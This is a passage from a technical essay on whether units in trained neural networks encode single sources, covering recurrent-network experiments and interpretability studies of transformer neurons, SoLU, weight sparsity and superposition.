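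The unit-level score of 0.00 may exaggerate the difference between the activation functions. A softplus unit that a task doesn't use can be nearly silent during that task, so setting it to zero has little effect. A tanh unit can be just as unresponsive to the stimulus while its activity stays near 1 or −1. Setting that unit to zero removes a constant that the rest of the network may rely on, which would count as collateral damage. Replacing each unit's activity with its average for the current task would be a fairer test of whether the task uses the unit's variation.

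Tasks that share a computation did not separate at any level. For DM1 paired with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, the best linear score was 0.05 with softplus and 0.00 with tanh. Scores were similar when DM1 was paired with a version in which the network also had to ignore irrelevant stimuli. This fits the shared motifs that Driscoll and colleagues found, and it shows that a flexible linear map doesn't automatically produce a dissociation. In the same paper, the gap between units and subspaces also appears in vision and language models.

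### Motion and color

One experiment by Saha and colleagues used variables closer to the theory's sources. Each network received noisy signals about motion and color, and a cue indicating which to report. The strengths of the two signals were independent, and every combination of their values could occur, so the range condition was met. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks of 256 units, and again described no penalty on activity or weights.

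The dissociation score was close to zero at the unit and orthogonal levels. At the linear level it reached about 0.28 with 15 dimensions for each variable. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion trials by about 39 percentage points and on color trials by less than 4. Removing the color subspace mainly lowered accuracy on color trials.

Two controls make it unlikely that the method created this separation. In one comparison, the learned maps had an average score of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled motion and color labels.

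The experiment also shows why decoding a source is weak evidence that the network uses it. For each variable, Saha and colleagues found the single direction of activity that best predicted its value. These directions explained about 77 percent of the variance in motion and 76 percent in color, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A unit could likewise carry information about a source even if that information has almost no influence on the output.

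Independent sources and full ranges were therefore not enough to produce single-source units in tanh networks. The theory also assumes nonnegative activities and energy costs, and these networks had neither, so the result doesn't contradict it. Because all the networks on this task used tanh, the result also doesn't show what a nonnegative activation function would have changed.

### Is nonnegativity the reason?

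Softplus networks had more specialized units than tanh networks, both in the 2019 experiments and in those of Saha and colleagues. But the two functions differ in more than the sign of their outputs. Softplus keeps growing for large positive inputs and is nearly flat for strongly negative ones, while tanh levels off in both directions.

Nonnegativity alone can't explain the difference. Adding 1 to the output of tanh makes every activity in the tanh networks nonnegative. If $z'=z+1$ is the new activity, then $Wz=Wz'-W\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so adjusting the biases and starting activities to compensate keeps the network's behavior the same. The weights and every unit's task variance also stay the same, so still only 30 percent of the units are specialized.

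In the theory, such a shift would increase energy use. Without an activity penalty, it doesn't increase the loss, so nonnegativity gives no code an advantage over its rotations. The shift could still affect training, because the gradient on each weight depends on the activity that the weight multiplies. This argument is not from the papers.

The results with rectified tanh are harder to interpret. Although it is never negative, it usually led to only two clusters in the 2019 experiments, as tanh did. Driscoll and colleagues, however, found that rectified tanh units specialized more than tanh units. The two studies used different measures (the number of clusters and the share of low variances), different penalties and different versions of the tasks.

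An "off" state may be a better explanation than nonnegativity. The input that indicates the task can push a softplus or ReLU unit to near zero, where it neither responds to the stimulus nor affects other units. A tanh unit that stops responding still sends a large constant signal, which the rest of the network has to offset. Rectified tanh also has an off state, so this idea fits the results of Driscoll and colleagues better than it fits the 2019 cluster counts.

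Training softplus, tanh and shifted tanh networks on the motion and color task, with and without an activity penalty, would distinguish between these explanations. It would also show whether the units encode single sources, which comparisons between tasks cannot show.

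## What do individual units in trained transformers encode?

In the experiments on small networks, researchers chose the sources and could check each unit against them, but no one has a complete list of the sources behind natural language. Plausible candidates include the language of a passage, whether a noun is singular or plural, and many narrower features, such as whether the text mentions a particular city. The sources probably outnumber the hidden units in a layer, whereas the theory requires at least one unit per source. Most sources are absent from most text, and many combinations hardly ever occur, such as a French poem that is also a computer program.

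Researchers therefore look for a related property, monosemanticity. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one feature that people would recognize, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A monosemantic unit is single-source only if its feature is one of the real sources, which can be hard to judge. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) classified 93 percent of the units associated with Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B as belonging to several languages, most often Chinese and Japanese. These units are mixed if each language is a source, but they may be single-source if the real source is, for example, the set of characters that Chinese and Japanese share.

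### The low cost of mixing rare features

Suppose two independent sources each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Two single-source units that copy them have a combined activity energy of $2p$. One unit that adds them has an energy of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s_1+s_2)^2\right]=2p+2p^2$$

The mixed unit therefore uses a fraction $p$ more energy. The difference is 50 percent if each source is present half the time, but only 0.1 percent if each is present in one of every 1,000 examples, like the rare features described earlier. A unit that sums $n$ such sources uses a fraction $(n-1)p$ more energy than $n$ separate units, so summing 100 of those rare features raises the energy by only about 10 percent. If the sources never occur together, summing them uses no extra energy.

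This calculation is not from the papers and compares only activity energy. If a unit adds two sources, its activity doesn't indicate which one is present, so the layer needs other units to distinguish them, and reading out the answer may then require larger weights. But if a layer has too few units for all its features, such a small saving in activity energy is unlikely to keep rare features in separate units, and ordinary language-model training doesn't reward that saving.

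### Content and style, syntax and meaning

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha and colleagues applied their three levels of modularity (unit, orthogonal and linear) to pretrained models as well as recurrent networks. The vision models included ResNets, VGGs, ConvNeXts and several kinds of vision transformer. The language models were GPT-2 XL and Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

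For the vision models, the transformation was trained on photographs redrawn in many artistic styles. The goal was to make the content parts of a layer's activities similar for images of the same scene, and the style parts similar for images in the same style. For the language models, the training data were paraphrases, which share a meaning, and sentences with the same grammatical template but different words.

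The test used one part at a time to find the nearest neighbor of an image or sentence. If the content part finds the same scene with accuracy $C$ and the style part with accuracy $S$, the content score is $(C-S)/C$. The score is 1 if only the content part finds the scene and 0 if both parts are equally accurate. The other three scores work the same way. The table gives results for the single nearest neighbor and uses Swin-Base, a vision transformer, as the vision example.

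| Permitted transformation | Swin-Base: content | Swin-Base: style | Pythia 410M: syntax | Pythia 410M: meaning | GPT-2 XL: syntax | GPT-2 XL: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Any invertible map | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Reordering the units would be enough to separate content from style if every unit carried one source and every source belonged to either content or style. In Swin-Base, reordering barely separated them, while rotations and invertible maps separated style well and content partly. Training with shuffled labels gave scores near zero, so the method did not create this structure itself. The meaning scores are harder to interpret because paraphrases often share words. Saha and colleagues removed subspaces from the recurrent networks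 to see which abilities suffered, but they did not do this with these models.

These tests mostly used the output of the next-to-last layer, averaged over an image or over all the tokens in a sentence. In a language model this output comes from the residual stream, whose coordinates training can rotate almost freely. The low scores for individual units are therefore unsurprising, and they provide little evidence about the feedforward hidden units.

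The VGGs and ResNets are a closer comparison because their ReLUs normally keep activities nonnegative. In four VGGs, reordering the units gave style scores between 0.28 and 0.53 but content scores between −0.20 and 0.11. In the ResNets, the content score stayed below 0.05 even with invertible maps. Nonnegative activities were evidently not enough to separate content and style into different units.

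### Early searches in the hidden units

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied the feedforward hidden units of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to detect more than 100 features, such as a text's language or a word's part of speech, from the activities of at most $k$ units. With $k=1$, the classifier uses the single unit that best predicts the feature.

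Some units in the middle layers seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text. One unit in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on the word "return" only in Go code. Setting one French unit to zero raised the smallest model's loss on French text by 8 percent and barely changed its loss on other languages. In the largest model, setting one such unit to zero raised the loss by only 0.2 percent, so other units probably carry much of the same information.

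In early layers, by contrast, many units could distinguish a compound such as "social security" from phrases containing only one of its words, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activities of three such units isolated "social security" almost perfectly. Word pairs suit this arrangement because only one pair can end at any given token, so mixing several pairs in one unit requires no extra activity energy.

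The early layers also tended to combine large input weights with large negative biases, which keep a unit nearly inactive until its total input is high. The affine theory instead assumes biases high enough that no unit ever clips, so the layers with the most mixing seem to be far from the conditions of the theorems.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is hard to prove that even their French units are monosemantic, because a unit could also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. A search that starts from chosen features also can't show what share of all units is selective.

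Comparing units across models avoids the need to choose features in advance. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated unit activities over 100 million tokens across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Between 1 and 5 percent of the units were universal, meaning that they consistently responded to the same inputs across models, and these units usually had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that universal units appear early in training, that over 80 percent of them remain universal later, and that silencing them significantly raises the loss.

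The share of single-source units could be higher or lower than the 1 to 5 percent of units that recur. A mixed unit can recur if every training run favors the same mixture, and a single-source unit can fail to recur if another run spreads its source over several units.

### Selectivity in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to different model families, including language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They matched two units if each was the other's most strongly correlated counterpart. The number of matches grew in proportion to the number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a model with 50 times as many units has 7 to 15 times as many matched units, so the share of its units that match is 14 to 31 percent of the smaller model's share. Untrained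 networks had few matches and no such trend.

The matched units also became more selective as models grew. For language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each unit's output weights with the directions that raise the probability of each token, then calculated the kurtosis of the results, which is high if a unit strongly affects only a few tokens. Kurtosis rose with model size for matched units and stayed near zero for the rest. It measures a unit's effect on the output, so it doesn't show how many sources determine the unit's activity. For vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a unit shared one visual feature. The share of units that passed rose with model size among matched units and fell among the others.

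One matched unit in Pythia 6.9B was highly specific to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activity to select JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false selections. An unmatched unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, only slightly better than random selection, which scored 0.06.

Other studies found few selective units. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested whether units distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. In every layer, fewer than 2 percent of units scored above 2 on an index of how differently a unit responds to the senses. That cutoff is strict, and most units would not be expected to distinguish these particular senses, so the figure is weak evidence about their selectivity for other features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's older model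 Claude 3 Sonnet, examined 50 randomly chosen units. These typically responded in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than features found by a sparse autoencoder.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) helps explain why the estimates differ so much. A transcoder is a wide, sparse layer trained to imitate a feedforward layer. Its features can read and write in any direction, so they need not line up with the original units. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as matching a unit if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with that unit's.

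Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, matched features were rare in early layers but accounted for roughly half of all feature activations in late layers. In the Gemma models' late layers, this share rose from 58 percent at 1 billion parameters to 83 percent at 27 billion. Many late-layer units therefore point in directions that are also useful in a separate method.

A unit can match a transcoder feature without being single-source. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a matched feature typically fired only about a third as often as its unit, so the unit was often active when the feature was not. In an interpretability test, units scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples included only their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples covered their full range of activity.

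Shabalin and Piotrowski count each gated unit as two features because its positive and negative activity respond to nearly orthogonal input directions. A unit that encodes one source with positive activity and another with negative activity would be mixed in the theory's sense, even if each sign were perfectly selective for its source.

They also looked for units that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases. The best unit for each phrase distinguished it from other text with an average AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the text that activated the unit most strongly almost never contained the phrase. The transcoder features passed this check for 76 percent of phrases. A unit can therefore score well as a classifier for a feature even when it mainly responds to something else.

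In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to make verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 hidden units preserved the behavior almost completely when the researchers held all other units at their average activity. In an earlier comparison, sets of hidden units could be about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the feedforward layers' outputs. This supports treating the hidden units as a privileged basis and the stream's coordinates as largely arbitrary. But each of the 200 units could also respond to other features on other text, so a small circuit can still consist of mixed units.

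### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function to encourage selective units. Unlike GELU, their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the units compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(t)_k=t_k\,\frac{e^{t_k}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

SoLU maps the input $(4,0,0,0)$ to about $(3.8,0,0,0)$. It maps $(2,2,2,2)$, which has the same length, to $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$, which is about a quarter as long as the first output. Spreading a feature over several units therefore weakens it. SoLU's outputs can still be negative, so it doesn't meet the theory's nonnegativity assumption.

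Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary transformers at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers. For each unit, evaluators read about 20 passages that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. They called the unit interpretable if, within a minute or two, they found one rule that explained at least 80 percent of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable units from about 35 to 60 percent. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 60 units from each model.

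SoLU alone hurt performance as much as making the model 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a layer normalization after it removed this cost, leaving performance equivalent to that of an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times the size. However, the normalization also cancels the shared denominator:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(t))=\mathrm{LN}(t\,e^{t})$$

A feature that SoLU weakened by spreading it over many units can therefore regain its strength. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that some features survived in this hidden form and became even harder to interpret. When they tested the normalization without SoLU in a 16-layer model, it accounted for about half of the gain in interpretability.

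They later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a unit's strongest responses don't show whether it is monosemantic at lower activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results support that concern. SoLU shows that changing the architecture can make strong responses more selective, but it doesn't show that the change produces single-source units.

### Transformers with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the weights sparse instead. They trained small transformers on Python code with AdamW, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every step. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. They also limited activations so that about 1 in 4 was nonzero.

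A limit on the number of weights can favor single-source units where weight decay does not. If two sources arrive on separate inputs, two single-source units need two nonzero input weights, while a pair of units rotated by 45 degrees needs four. The sum of squared weights is the same for both pairs. The limit also breaks the rotation symmetry of the residual stream, because rotating a sparse matrix usually replaces its zeros with nonzero weights. (This comparison is a direct calculation, not a result from the paper.)

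Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One coordinate detected quotation marks, and another was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

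On the full training data, some of this circuit's nodes responded to exactly one feature, but others did not. The paper did not report what share of all hidden units was single-source. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights had a clear interpretation, far more than in an ordinary model.

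For a fixed total number of weights, including zeros, setting more of them to zero makes predictions worse. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

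Neither SoLU nor weight sparsity isolates the theory's conditions. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would train otherwise identical transformers with ReLU or GELU, each with and without a penalty on squared activity. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared the two functions, but in small networks that weren't transformers and had no activity penalty. Dravid and colleagues provide indirect evidence that exact nonnegativity isn't necessary for some units to form, since many units in OPT models, which use ReLU, match units in Pythia models, which use GELU.

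### Why are so many units mixed?

The most common explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have units by letting features share them. Dravid and colleagues propose a model of how a network might divide its $N$ units among features. The feature of rank $r$ has importance $w_r\propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$, and its isolation $s_r$ measures how much it dominates the unit that carries it best. The network chooses the isolations to maximize

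$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_r s_r\leq\kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns. At the optimum, $s_r=(r_0/r)^\beta-1$ for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and $s_r=0$ for the rest. The most important features get nearly clean units, while the less important ones stay mixed. The cutoff grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so larger networks have more clean units but a smaller share of them. The measured powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

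The limit on total isolation comes from a bound on activity energy, so energy matters in the superposition model too. But in that model features outnumber units by assumption, while the theory of Whittington and colleagues describes layers with enough units for every source. We would expect clean units for common features under both, because mixing common features takes more energy in the modularity theory, and common features tend to be more important in the superposition model. We therefore can't tell from the French units which explanation is right.

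Other results suggest that features share units because there are too few units. SoLU without the extra normalization made sharing more difficult and hurt performance, as we would expect if sharing is useful. In the two-word phrase test, units in ordinary models almost never passed, but those in Gemma 4 26B passed for 20 percent of phrases. That model divides its feedforward layers into many experts and so has far more units. It also differs from the other models in other ways, so this result is only suggestive.

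Mixing could also begin by chance. If each feature goes to the unit that happens to start closest to it, then with 1,000 features and 10,000 units, about 50 pairs of features would share a unit, even though roughly 90 percent of units would remain unused. These figures are a simple probability estimate, not a result from the papers. If the features that share a unit are rare, separating them later would save little energy. Comparing random seeds can't easily distinguish chance from a shortage of units, because both can produce different mixtures in different runs. Chance is a poor explanation for selective units, however, because essentially no units passed the test for specialization when Abedsoltan and colleagues randomized the directions of their trained weights.

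Some apparent mixing may come from choosing features that are too narrow. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) found that language models represent concepts by adding the contributions of groups of units, so the same unit can help represent several concepts. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with separate units for being alive, being female and soccer. All three units would be single-source, but a search for one unit that detects the whole combination would fail.
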